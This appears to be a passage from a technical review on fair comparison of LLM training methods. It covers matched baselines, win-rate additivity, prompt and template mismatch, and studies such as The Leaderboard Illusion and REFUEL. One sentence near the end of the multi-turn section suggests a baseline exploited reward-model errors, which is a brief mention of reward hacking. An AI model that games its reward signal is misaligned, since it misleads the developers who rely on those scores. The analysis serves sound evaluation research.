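The first route adds up to 38.6 points and the second to 39.3, but the direct comparison gives 35.6. The discrepancy grows with larger gains. If two successive improvements each won 95 percent of the time, adding their gains over 50 percent would give an impossible win rate of 140 percent.

Subtracting win rates against the original baseline is no better. The new model wins 85.6 percent of those comparisons and the matched baseline wins 80.2 percent. The difference is 5.4 points, but the new model's direct lead over the matched baseline is 8.4 points. If the mismatch correction had been 3.0 instead of 1.2, the same 0.3 gain in target quality would have raised the win rate against the original baseline by only 0.7 points. A badly mismatched baseline can therefore make a real difference between methods look negligible.

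Soft win rates have the same problem. In Zhang and Ranganath's example of preferences of 60 and 70 percent, adding their margins over 50 percent would predict 80 percent, while Bradley-Terry gives 77.8 percent. The odds multiply for single answers to one prompt, but this rule fails when the probabilities are averaged over many prompts.

Differences in average reward do add up, so researchers should split those and report each win rate from a direct comparison. If a language-model judge only picks winners, there are no rewards to average. Researchers can instead have it compare all six pairs among the four models, fit a Bradley-Terry score to each model, and split the differences in those scores, although the split is then only as reliable as the fit.

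### A baseline that is saturated at home

Without a matched baseline, readers have to look for indirect signs of mismatch, such as a baseline that scores near the maximum on its own training prompts but poorly on deployment prompts. For example, its answers might fall 0.2 points short of the best that anyone can sample on the training prompts, but 1.7 points short on the deployment prompts. The method can evidently train a model to give excellent answers, so the obvious suspicion is that the training prompts were too different from the deployment prompts.

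Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, provide an unusually clean case. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. The test prompts either renamed the moves, for example as numbers, or set harder puzzles. A program checked whether the model solved each puzzle, so the scores are success rates and involve no reward model. For a Qwen model they were:

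| Training | Original names | New names, average of three sets | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 |
| SFT, varied names | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed names | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

When both methods train on fixed names, reinforcement learning seems far better than SFT at handling new instructions, scoring 0.67 to SFT's 0. But SFT with varied names does even better. The researchers also gave the fixed-name SFT model prompts with numbered moves but accepted only answers that used the original names. It solved 93 percent of the puzzles, so it could still play the game but was ignoring the new instructions.

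Nobody ran the fourth model, reinforcement learning with varied names, but its success rate could not have exceeded 1, so the gain from switching method under matched conditions is at most 0.12. The interaction is therefore −0.55 or lower. The gain attributed to reinforcement learning is 0.67 if the method changes first and at most 0.12 if the names change first.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the 0.67, because that model had first trained briefly on worked reasoning, whereas the SFT models in the table learned only from final moves. SFT on worked reasoning with fixed names averaged 0.58 on the new names, which reduces the advantage of reinforcement learning to about 0.08. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its test scores, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

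The puzzle case is clean because renaming the moves doesn't change the difficulty. Ordinary deployment prompts, however, may be harder than the training prompts. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, and the accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 3 to 15 percent on one and 11 to 14 percent on the other. The likely cause was that the new images were slightly harder, since keeping only the easiest candidate images for ImageNet restored the original accuracy almost exactly. A drop in performance outside the training setting is therefore not enough to show a mismatch between training and deployment.

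In the Sokoban experiment, varied names did not help with the harder puzzles, where success fell from 0.19 to 0.09. But a difference in difficulty can itself be a mismatch between training and test. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training helped less as this difference grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training questions. Training on hard prompts may therefore remove some of the shortfall on them, but some may remain whatever the training data.

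The baseline's average rewards on the two sets of prompts can't be compared, because the reward scores for each prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. Headroom avoids this problem, but the best sampled answer may be a poor guide to what is possible on a difficult prompt. The home prompts should also be new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, because a model can memorize good answers to the exact prompts it trained on.

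Comparing the baseline with its own starting model on both sets of prompts gives a better clue. The constants cancel in this comparison, and the difficulty of the prompts affects both models. If training put the baseline 2.0 points ahead on home prompts but only 0.3 ahead on deployment prompts, most of what it learned has failed to carry over.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) applies the same idea to exam accuracy. On one exam, the untrained model scored 4.2 points below its average across exams for that reactor type, and the best trained version scored 6.2 points below its own average, which suggests that the exam was hard. On another, the deficit grew from 3.7 points to 10.7 after fine-tuning, which the study attributes to a gap in the training data. Its claim that difficulty cannot explain this is too strong. Each exam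 has about 50 questions, so a single score has a standard error of nearly 7 points. On the 2018 exam for the same reactor type, the untrained model scored 18 points above its average and the fine-tuned model only 1 point above, an even larger decline relative to average that the study does not attribute to missing data.

The starting-model comparison can also mislead when deployment prompts leave little room for improvement, or when the reward model gives nearly the same score to different answers to the same prompt. Only retraining the old method under deployment conditions shows whether retraining helps.

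### Which gain matters

A product manager could reasonably object that users don't care whether an answer improved because of a better method or fresher prompts. The new model in the example is 1.5 points better on the prompts that users send, and 86 percent is a fair estimate of how often the reward model scores its answer higher.

That is right, and the total effect is the correct number for deciding which of two existing models to deploy. But when deciding which method to adopt, another option is to use the old method with the new data, which would beat the current model 80 percent of the time. If the new method doubles the cost of training, the extra spending adds 0.3 points rather than 1.5.

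The split also matters to anyone who wants to reuse a published result. A laboratory whose training data already match its deployment should expect a gain closer to 0.3 points. A company that gets the full 1.5 points may lose much of that gain as users change what they ask, until it retrains on newer prompts.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, examined whether published gains last once the baseline is matched. Before testing several mathematics models, they gave each the same extra training in two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage used a single question with a known answer to teach the format. The second used the benchmark's questions without their answers and rewarded whichever answer most of the model's attempts agreed on.

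According to the models' original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were on average 27 points more accurate than the model they started from. After the extra training, the gap almost disappeared, and the starting model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. A version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept a consistent advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But their extra training is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may have taught the starting model some of the same skills as the original fine-tuning. Under either explanation, someone choosing a method learns that a procedure that takes little compute closes most of the gap. The experiment measured accuracy, so its 27-point figure can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on a reward-model win rate.

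Researchers also need to describe exactly how they matched the baseline. When Wang and Heckel instead used SFT on 1,000 examples as the extra training, accuracy on one benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which public dataset the examples came from. A researcher could make the gain from a new method look large or small by choosing how to match the baseline.

The gain in target quality also depends on the test prompts. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats the gap between two models as an average of their gaps at each level of difficulty, weighted by the share of test questions at that level. In the worked example, a new method that adds 0.6 points on hard prompts and nothing on easy ones would gain 0.3 points on an even mix, but only 0.12 on real users' prompts if a fifth of those are hard.

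### Methods that make matching possible

Sometimes the new method's advantage is that it can train under deployment conditions, which the old method cannot easily do. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes such a difference between two preference-optimization methods. DPO needs labelled pairs of answers to every prompt it trains on. PPO needs them only for its reward model, so the policy can train on separate prompts without human labels.

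A company with a million recent user prompts and no budget for new labels could therefore train on them with PPO but not with ordinary DPO. If DPO is the old method in the example, the company cannot make the model that scores 7.2. It must choose between the models that score 6.0 and 7.5, and the whole difference should be credited to PPO.

A fair comparison here gives both methods the same data, labels, computing power and money, and lets each make the best use of them. Holding the training conditions equal as well would remove the advantage under study. This comparison also avoids crediting a new method for a closer match to deployment that its rival could have achieved with the same resources.

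The four-model split still shows what PPO's advantage depends on. The company could have its reward model label pairs of answers to the new prompts and then run DPO on those pairs. If this costs little, or if human labels become cheap, the company can train the matched baseline, and PPO's advantage shrinks to the difference between the two matched models. If PPO's main merit is access to better-matched data, it is worth adopting while that data is hard to get in other ways.

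### Statistical methods for explaining a drop in performance

Training four models is expensive, and statisticians have developed ways to study mismatch with just one. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) take a trained model that does worse in a target setting, Q, than in its training setting, P, and ask how much of the drop comes from different inputs and how much from a different relationship between inputs and outcomes.

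The difficulty is that they can compare the two relationships only on inputs that occur in both settings. They therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are an input's densities in the two settings, its density in S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Write L_P(x) and L_Q(x) for the model's expected loss on input x in each setting, where a loss is any measure of error, and write E_P, E_Q and E_S for averages over the three distributions. Then

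increase in loss = (E_S[L_P] − E_P[L_P]) + E_S[L_Q − L_P] + (E_Q[L_Q] − E_S[L_Q]).

The first term is large if familiar but harder inputs have become more common. The middle term measures changes in outcomes for the same inputs, and the last measures poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. To estimate these terms, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which setting an input came from, then give more weight to inputs that the classifier can't reliably assign to either setting.

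They tried this on census data, with a model that predicted whether people had jobs. A model trained in West Virginia lost 8.4 points of accuracy in Maryland, and they attributed 6.3 of those points to the middle term. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states, and including it raised accuracy in Maryland from 61 to 70 percent. Another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, lost 17.4 points on the general population. Nearly all of that loss came from the last term, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent.

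The method compares only two settings at a time and assumes that they share some inputs and that performance is an average of losses on individual cases. Cai and colleagues accept that the division between the first and last terms can be somewhat arbitrary, since both concern changes in the inputs.

For a language model whose performance has saturated on its training prompts, P would be those prompts and Q the deployment prompts. A large last term would fit the mismatch explanation, but it could also arise if the unfamiliar prompts are hard for every model. The loss could be the probability of losing to a fixed reference answer on the same prompt. Raw rewards would not work, because the first and last terms compare different prompts and the free constants would not cancel.

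Another of their experiments shows that making training and deployment look alike is not enough to correct a mismatch. They examined a method that trains a classifier of satellite images so that its representations of old and new images are hard to tell apart. The method cut the accuracy lost to differences in the inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the middle term rose from zero to 5.3, so the total loss barely changed.

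*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles several simultaneous changes by averaging each one's effect over every order in which they could occur. This average is the Shapley value from game theory, and the averaged effects always add up to the total effect. With only two changes, it gives the 1.15 and 0.35 found earlier. In a simulation with hospital records, the method attributed 29.5 percent of a model's increased error to a difference in patients' ages that the researchers had partly introduced. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the drop in performance by 36.6 percent.

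Their assumptions are stricter. The researcher must know which variables cause which and observe all of them. The changes must be independent of one another, and every kind of case in the target setting must be possible in the original one. These conditions are hard to meet for conversations with a language model, because a new group of users may change the topics, wording and preferred style of answer all at once.

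Both methods reweight the results of a model that already exists. They can estimate how the old baseline would score on a different mix of prompts, but not how the old method would score after training on that mix. In the worked example, they could help explain why the old baseline averages only 6.0 on deployment prompts, but finding the 7.2 would still require training the matched baseline.

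## Mismatched prompts and example answers

Few papers train all four models needed to tell whether a method wins because it is better or because its training data more closely matches deployment. But several train two or three of them, and their results show how much a win rate can shift when only the training data changes. That data may differ from deployment in its prompts, its example answers, or the earlier turns of a conversation.

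### Prompts from the same source as the test

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies that serve their own models to the site can collect the prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

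One experiment tested how training on Chatbot Arena data affects a model by running SFT three times on the same 7-billion-parameter base model, with identical settings and 1,300 training steps each time. Only the share of examples from Chatbot Arena differed. The other examples came from a private mix of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and coding data. GPT-4o then judged each model's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the original Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. The models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

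| Share of Chatbot Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Of the four models in the decomposition, this experiment includes only the two trained with the old method, one under the old conditions and one under conditions close to those of the test. If Bradley-Terry holds, the win rates in the table imply that the model with the most Arena data would beat the model with none in roughly 76 percent of direct comparisons. A laboratory that switched to Arena data and a new training method at the same time could attribute that 76 percent win rate to the method even if the method had no effect.

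Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 percent as a relative gain of 112 percent, but that figure depends on the opponent. Against a weaker opponent that the first model beat half the time, the same improvement would raise the win rate from 50 to 76 percent, a relative gain of 53 percent.

The gain may not come entirely from the prompts. Each Arena example included an answer as well as a prompt, and those answers may have been better than the ones they replaced, or closer to the style that GPT-4o rates higher. Isolating the effect of the prompts would require the same teacher model to answer both sets. Prompts also recur on Chatbot Arena. In a sample of prompts sent to Cohere's models, 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. The training data may therefore have included copies of some Arena-Hard prompts, in which case the model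 trained on actual test questions as well as similar ones.

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to Chatbot Arena. The scores are evidence that the models gained no general knowledge, but MMLU is multiple choice, and learning to write better open-ended answers might not raise a model's score on it. Comparing answers to open-ended prompts from another source, with the same judge, would have been a better test of whether the improvement carries over.

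LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the result does not show a 112 percent gain on the live site, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a language-model judge, with no human votes. This objection is fair. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with the human leaderboard, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained to suit the prompts. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still gives the figure, and specifies that it is for Arena-Hard. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The objection does little to weaken the experiment as evidence about mismatch, because most comparisons of training methods also report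 a judged win rate on fixed prompts.

A baseline can also stop matching users as their prompts change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 to 43.5 percent, so a baseline that matched the site's users in 2023 would have matched them badly by 2025.

### Changing the prompts alone

Sun and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment, which changed the prompts but had the same fine-tuned model write the answers to be compared. They trained their 8B model with DPO on either synthetic prompts or prompts from lmsys-1M, a public collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. The true judge and the test opponent were the same as in their other experiments. Each figure below averages three training runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the win rate.

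| Test prompts | Training prompts | Win rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users' prompts | Real users' prompts | 70.5 ± 1.2% | 5.503 |
| Real users' prompts | Synthetic | 67.3 ± 1.0% | 5.487 |
| AlpacaEval | Real users' prompts | 71.6 ± 2.0% | 5.600 |
| AlpacaEval | Synthetic | 73.3 ± 1.1% | 5.635 |

Training on real users' prompts instead of synthetic ones raised the win rate on real users' prompts by about 3 points. On AlpacaEval, which neither training set was designed to match, the synthetic prompts did slightly better, perhaps because they were more similar to AlpacaEval's instructions. Real users' prompts are therefore not better training material in general, and a researcher who tested only on AlpacaEval would have concluded that the synthetic set was better.

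The effect is far smaller than the one Singh and colleagues found, and two features of the design may help explain why. Both DPO runs started from a model already trained on 100,000 answers to lmsys-1M prompts, so even the mismatched run began with a good deal of matched training. Sun and colleagues also chose settings and stopping points by the reward on a separate set of real users' prompts, which would have helped the synthetic run on the matched test.

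This experiment trained one method under two conditions, and the paper's main results supply a third model, online RPO, trained on real users' prompts from the same starting point. Online RPO reached an average reward of 5.660 on that test. Its total gain over DPO with synthetic prompts is 0.173, of which 0.016 comes from correcting the mismatch and 0.157 from changing the method. On AlpacaEval, where online RPO averaged 5.685, the total gain is only 0.050. Correcting the mismatch there lowers the reward by 0.035 and changing the method raises it by 0.085, so a comparison with the unmatched baseline would understate the new method's gain. Calculating the interaction between method and prompt source would also require online RPO trained on synthetic prompts, which is missing.

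### Weak example answers and a strong critic

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces human raters with a language model that picks the better of two answers. In 2023, developers of open models often began with SFT on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then ran preference optimization on choices made by GPT-4, which brought large gains. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether those gains came from preference optimization or from bringing in a stronger model. They use "teacher" for the model that writes the example answers and "critic" for the model that chooses between answers.

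In one study, researchers held the prompts fixed, using about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The collection already included GPT-3.5's answers, and the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts. They trained some models by SFT alone, on one teacher's answers to all the prompts. They trained others by SFT on a tenth of the prompts and by DPO on the rest. Each DPO pair contained a teacher's answer and the model's own, and a critic model chose between them. A tenth of the prompts was enough for the SFT stage because more examples had barely improved Llama 7B.

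For the test, the critic also acted as the judge. It compared each model's answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, using the same written instructions as in training. This gave AI feedback every advantage, since the models had trained directly on the judge's preferences. With GPT-4 as the critic, the results were:

| Training | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher |
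|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | The usual baseline | As good as or better than GPT-3.5 examples plus AI feedback |
| SFT, then AI feedback | More than 10 points above the usual baseline for most models | Little or no better than SFT alone |

Every model except Llama 7B gained over 10 points. The pattern was the same with Claude as the critic and stronger teacher.

If teacher quality is treated as a proxy for training conditions, all four models needed to measure the interaction exist here. The interaction is strongly negative, since AI feedback adds a lot after weak examples and almost nothing after strong ones. In the usual comparison, preference optimization got credit for a gain that SFT could have achieved with GPT-4's answers.

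The cause is a gap between the teacher, which writes the example answers, and the critic, which chooses between pairs of answers. GPT-3.5's answers contain little information about which answers GPT-4 would rate higher, and GPT-4's choices supply some of it. When GPT-4 also writes the examples, its choices add much less. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality, in which the teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference optimization improves the student, but the pairs it learns from contain few excellent answers, so imitating the teacher earns a higher average reward. In the simulation, feedback could win if the student sometimes wrote answers above the 80th percentile for the critic to pick out.

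The simulation can't be the whole explanation, because it draws both answers in each pair from the student, while every pair in the real experiments included a teacher's answer. The base model also affected win rates. Mistral 7B's win rate fell only from 71.1 to 68.5 percent when it trained on preferences between Llama 7B's answers instead of its own, and Llama 7B's rose only from 45.0 to 47.6 percent when it trained on preferences between Mistral's answers.

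In both a teacher-critic gap and a training-deployment gap, an outdated training set weakens the baseline, and retraining the old method on better data removes most of the new method's advantage. Matching the training prompts more closely to current use helps with the kinds of prompt users send now, but the benefit may disappear when they start asking something else. A better teacher gives the model better answers to the same prompts, and that benefit should survive a change of users. The improvement in target quality comes from the data, however, not from preference optimization.

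In the decisive comparisons, the same model was teacher, critic and judge, so part of the benefit may still come from SFT on its answers teaching the student habits that the judge scores highly in its own writing. Measuring how much this contributed would require an independent judge or human raters.

The result also does not show that preference optimization is useless with human feedback. Sharma and colleagues note that its gains over training on human-written examples are well documented, and suggest that people find it easier to recognize a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one.

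### Preference training after strong examples

The models in that study are now old, and later work gives preference training a larger role. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training methods, concludes that SFT followed by reinforcement learning typically achieves the best reported performance when developers can train a reliable reward model. It considers SFT essential when a model is unfamiliar with a task or rarely produces a good answer, because reinforcement learning then has few successes to build on. These conditions are sensible, but the best reported results don't come from a controlled comparison. A two-stage recipe often uses more data and compute than SFT alone, and its second stage may use a stronger critic.

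Sun and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence that preference training can improve a model already trained on strong examples. Their fine-tuned models had imitated Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a far larger model from the same family as the judge. Three rounds of DPO, each with new answers from the latest policy, still raised the 8B model's win rate against its starting point to 68.0, 76.1 and 83.0 percent.

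This result seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues because the two studies used different pairs. Sun and colleagues' preferred answer was the best of several that the policy had written, which can be better than a typical answer from the teacher. The simulation predicts that feedback will beat imitation under that condition. The win rates also exaggerate the size of the difference, because the scores are close together and hard scoring counts even a small lead as a full win. The average reward rose by only 0.46 points over the three rounds.

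Sun and colleagues' relevant comparison of SFT and preference optimization used only strong examples. They did not train both models with a weak teacher. They also did not train an SFT model on the teacher's answers to the preference prompts, so the measured gain from preference optimization includes any gain that more imitation would have produced. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this gain would be small, but they measured the effect of extra examples on a different model.

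One way to remove the teacher's advantage is to give both methods the same target answers. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for text generation by using the reference text that SFT imitates as the preferred answer in each DPO pair. The rejected answer is a continuation written by a model. Any advantage for DPO then has to come from the contrast with the rejected text or from easier optimization.

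### Learning to continue its own conversations

After the first turn, a chatbot's prompt includes its own earlier answers as well as the user's messages. Many training methods instead use recorded dialogues, training the model to write only the last answer and treating everything before it as a fixed prompt. If the assistant in the recordings always sets up a mathematics problem correctly, the model learns to finish correct solutions. In deployment, it sometimes makes a mistake in its first answer and then has to respond to a student confused by that mistake, but it was never trained on such a conversation.

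Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, propose a method called REFUEL that trains on the model's own conversations. The model talks to a simulated user, and the procedure picks a random turn. From that point the model writes two different answers, y and y′, and continues both conversations to the end. A reward model scores each complete conversation, and training adjusts the policy so that

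(1/η) × [log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) − log(π_new(y′) / π_old(y′))] ≈ R − R′,

where R and R′ are the two conversations' rewards and η controls the size of the change. The policy becomes more likely to give an answer that leads to a better conversation, even if the benefit appears several turns later.

Their theory shows how a mismatch in histories enters the result. After T rounds of training on conversations of H turns, at least one of the policies falls short of a good comparison policy by no more than a constant times

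H√(1/T) + H√(C_s × C_y × ε).

Here ε is the average squared error on the training conversations. C_s is the largest ratio, across conversation histories, of how often the comparison policy reaches a history to how often training did, and C_y is the same ratio for answers. If C_s grows from 1 to 100, the second term grows tenfold even if ε stays the same. A low training error therefore guarantees little about conversations that are rare in the training data.

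REFUEL changes both the source of the history and the turns that the model learns from, so it needs the four-model comparison, which Gao and colleagues ran. The other three models were trained with REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends, or a multi-turn version of it. All four started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulated the user, and GPT-4 judged 500 conversations against those of the starting model.

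| History in training | Turns trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Win rate, turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last only | 60.0% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Model's own | Last only | 55.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Recorded | Any turn | 58.3% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Model's own (REFUEL) | Any turn | 55.2% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

The total gain is 5.1 points. Using the model's own history accounts for 2.5 to 2.7 points, depending on the order of the changes, and training on any turn accounts for the rest. Win-rate points are not generally additive, but the error is tiny this close to 50 percent. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would have made the new objective's contribution look about twice as large as it is.

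Differences of 2 or 3 points are close to the noise in a test of this size. The pattern across turns is better evidence. At the first turn, where there is no history to mismatch, the models trained on recorded dialogues were ahead. By the fifth turn, among models trained only on last answers, the one trained on its own conversations led by 9.4 points, about three standard errors. Models trained on their own conversations were also ahead on average with two other training methods, by 2.0 points for DPO and 3.7 for RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning.

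Some of that advantage may come from familiarity with the simulated user. The models that trained on their own conversations did so with the same simulator used in the test, while the others learned from the users in the recordings. This difference may also help explain why the 8B model trained with REFUEL outperformed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the last two turns. The larger model had not trained with the simulator, and it trailed by only 3.2 points at the fifth turn.

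A further experiment removed the simulator by taking the user's questions, in order, from existing dialogues. GPT-4 again judged the conversations against the starting model's:

| History in training | Turns trained | Anthropic HH | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last only | 79.6% | 70.4% |
| Model's own | Last only | 80.2% | 73.4% |
| Recorded | Any turn | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| Model's own (REFUEL) | Any turn | 82.8% | 79.6% |

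Anthropic HH is a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraInteract contains complex reasoning tasks. Models trained on their own history still did better in every matched pair, so the simulator was not the only reason for their advantage.

The interaction is now positive, and on UltraInteract it is very large. Training on any turn lowered the win rate by 36 points with recorded histories and raised it by 6.2 points with histories the model generated itself. It's unclear why the recorded version did so badly, but a single unlucky run is probably not the reason, because an RLOO version also failed, with a win rate of 33.3 percent. A team would have been right to adopt the new objective only if it could generate its own conversations.

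These win rates come from a language-model judge, and reward-model scores did not always give the same ranking. On UltraInteract, the reward model used in training gave its highest average score, 0.93, to the mismatched baseline, which was trained on the last answers of recorded dialogues. REFUEL, which corrects the mismatch, scored 0.87, although its win rate under GPT-4 was 9.2 points higher. The baseline had also drifted further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of 121.7 against 93.2, so it may have exploited the reward model's errors more.

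## Mismatched prompt formats and decoding settings

A comparison between two models can be unfair even when both answer the same questions. Software usually puts each question into a template before passing it to the model, and the template may add an instruction to reason step by step and markers for the end of the user's message. Decoding settings control how random the answers are, how long they can be and how many the model writes. A baseline that handles the test's template badly scores below its real ability, so training that only makes it familiar with the template can be mistaken for an improvement in that ability.

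Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with known answers. A program checks the model's final answer against the key, so a new method can hardly win by exploiting an evaluator's preferences, and any inflated gain almost certainly comes from how the methods were compared. These studies measure accuracy, not reward-model win rates, so their effect sizes do not carry over. The same mechanism should still apply, because a reward model will also give low scores to a baseline that rambles under a bad template.

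The checker's weakness is that it has to find the final answer before it can mark it. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a program could extract no answer from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 2,492 factual questions, compared with only 63 for a reinforcement-learning model from the same family. On the questions both models answered, their accuracy was 17.4 and 17.1 percent respectively, so a test that marks blanks as errors would favor the second model even though it was no more accurate when both answered. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 had fewer blanks than DeepSeek-V3 (81 versus 480) but was also more accurate on the questions both answered (34.6 versus 27.5 percent).

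### Templates that lower the starting score

In early 2025, many researchers applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers directly to base models, which have learned only to continue text. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, on five mathematics benchmarks with four prompt formats. The last column gives the 7B model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

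| Format | 1.5B, average | 7B, average | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's template | 24.2% | 26.5% | 50.6% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% | 69.0% |

The paper describes dropping the template as an improvement of about 60 percent, but that is the relative gain of the bare question over the four worked examples. Compared with Qwen's own template, the bare question raised the averages by 37 and 44 percent.

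Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining text, which would have taught the base models to answer a bare question. The Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer the question when they had a suitable template, so removing the template is not a general remedy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models, and concluded that papers have probably underestimated these models' accuracy before training.

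The next experiment trained the 1.5B model with reinforcement learning under three of the formats. Given suitable training questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40 percent, so the gain was about 32 points with DeepSeek-R1's template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 with no template. DeepSeek-R1's template had damaged the model's performance, and reinforcement learning restored it. A comparison of two training methods by their gains, with a different template for each, could therefore credit one with more than four times the improvement of the other solely because of the template.

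The effect of the training questions depended on the template. With Qwen's template, training on grade-school word problems gave the best result, nearly doubling accuracy on the much harder test problems. Grade-school problems are unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so the training must mostly have reinforced reasoning the model could already do. With DeepSeek-R1's template, which fitted the model worst, narrow question sets led to a lower final score.

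### Reported and remeasured baselines

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the accuracy each paper reported for its starting model with Qwen's official figures or with the standardized evaluation in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu also worked on. Most of the seven papers reported baselines so low that the three could not tell how much the training had helped. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's properly measured accuracy.

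*Spurious Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on several kinds of reward. It reported a gain of 28.8 points on MATH-500 from correct rewards and a smaller gain from random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the gain from random rewards as still unexplained. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The remeasured baselines below come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

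| | *Spurious Rewards*, correct rewards | One training example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported starting accuracy | about 49% | 36.0% |
| Reported trained accuracy | about 78% | 73.6% |
| Reported gain | 28.8 points | 37.6 points |
| Remeasured starting accuracy | 64.3% | 51.7% |
| Gain over the remeasured baseline | about 14 points | 21.9 points |

The last row mixes two test setups, which is a weakness. If the better setup would also have raised the trained models' scores, the true gains are larger than the table suggests. Chandak and colleagues worked from published scores, and they ask researchers to release the trained models and their individual answers with future papers so others can rerun the comparison.

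Hochlehnert and colleagues ran a matched test on other trained models. In the same setup as the base model, three reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 76.5 and 79.4 percent on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the base model's 64.3. A version of the 1.5B model gained 21.8 points. Those figures are close to the last row of the table, so I'd guess a matched test would have found roughly half of the reported gains. Even half may be too high, because Liu and colleagues got 69.0 percent from the 7B base model when they prompted it with only the question.

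Wang and colleagues accept part of the criticism, though they were not replying to it. They write that format correction may explain most of the improvement from some training examples and a similarly large part of the improvement from the full training set. Their other results also support this explanation. The best-known training example is a problem about finding a wind speed, and the untrained model could already do everything except reliably compute the final cube root. The answer key lists that root as 12.8, although it is closer to 12.7. Training with only a term that encourages more varied output, and no reward for correctness, raised accuracy by 27.4 points.

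There is also evidence that formatting is not the whole explanation, because the gains continued for longer than the model should need to learn where to put the final answer. When trained on a different single example, the model mastered that problem within 100 steps, but its average score on six benchmarks rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

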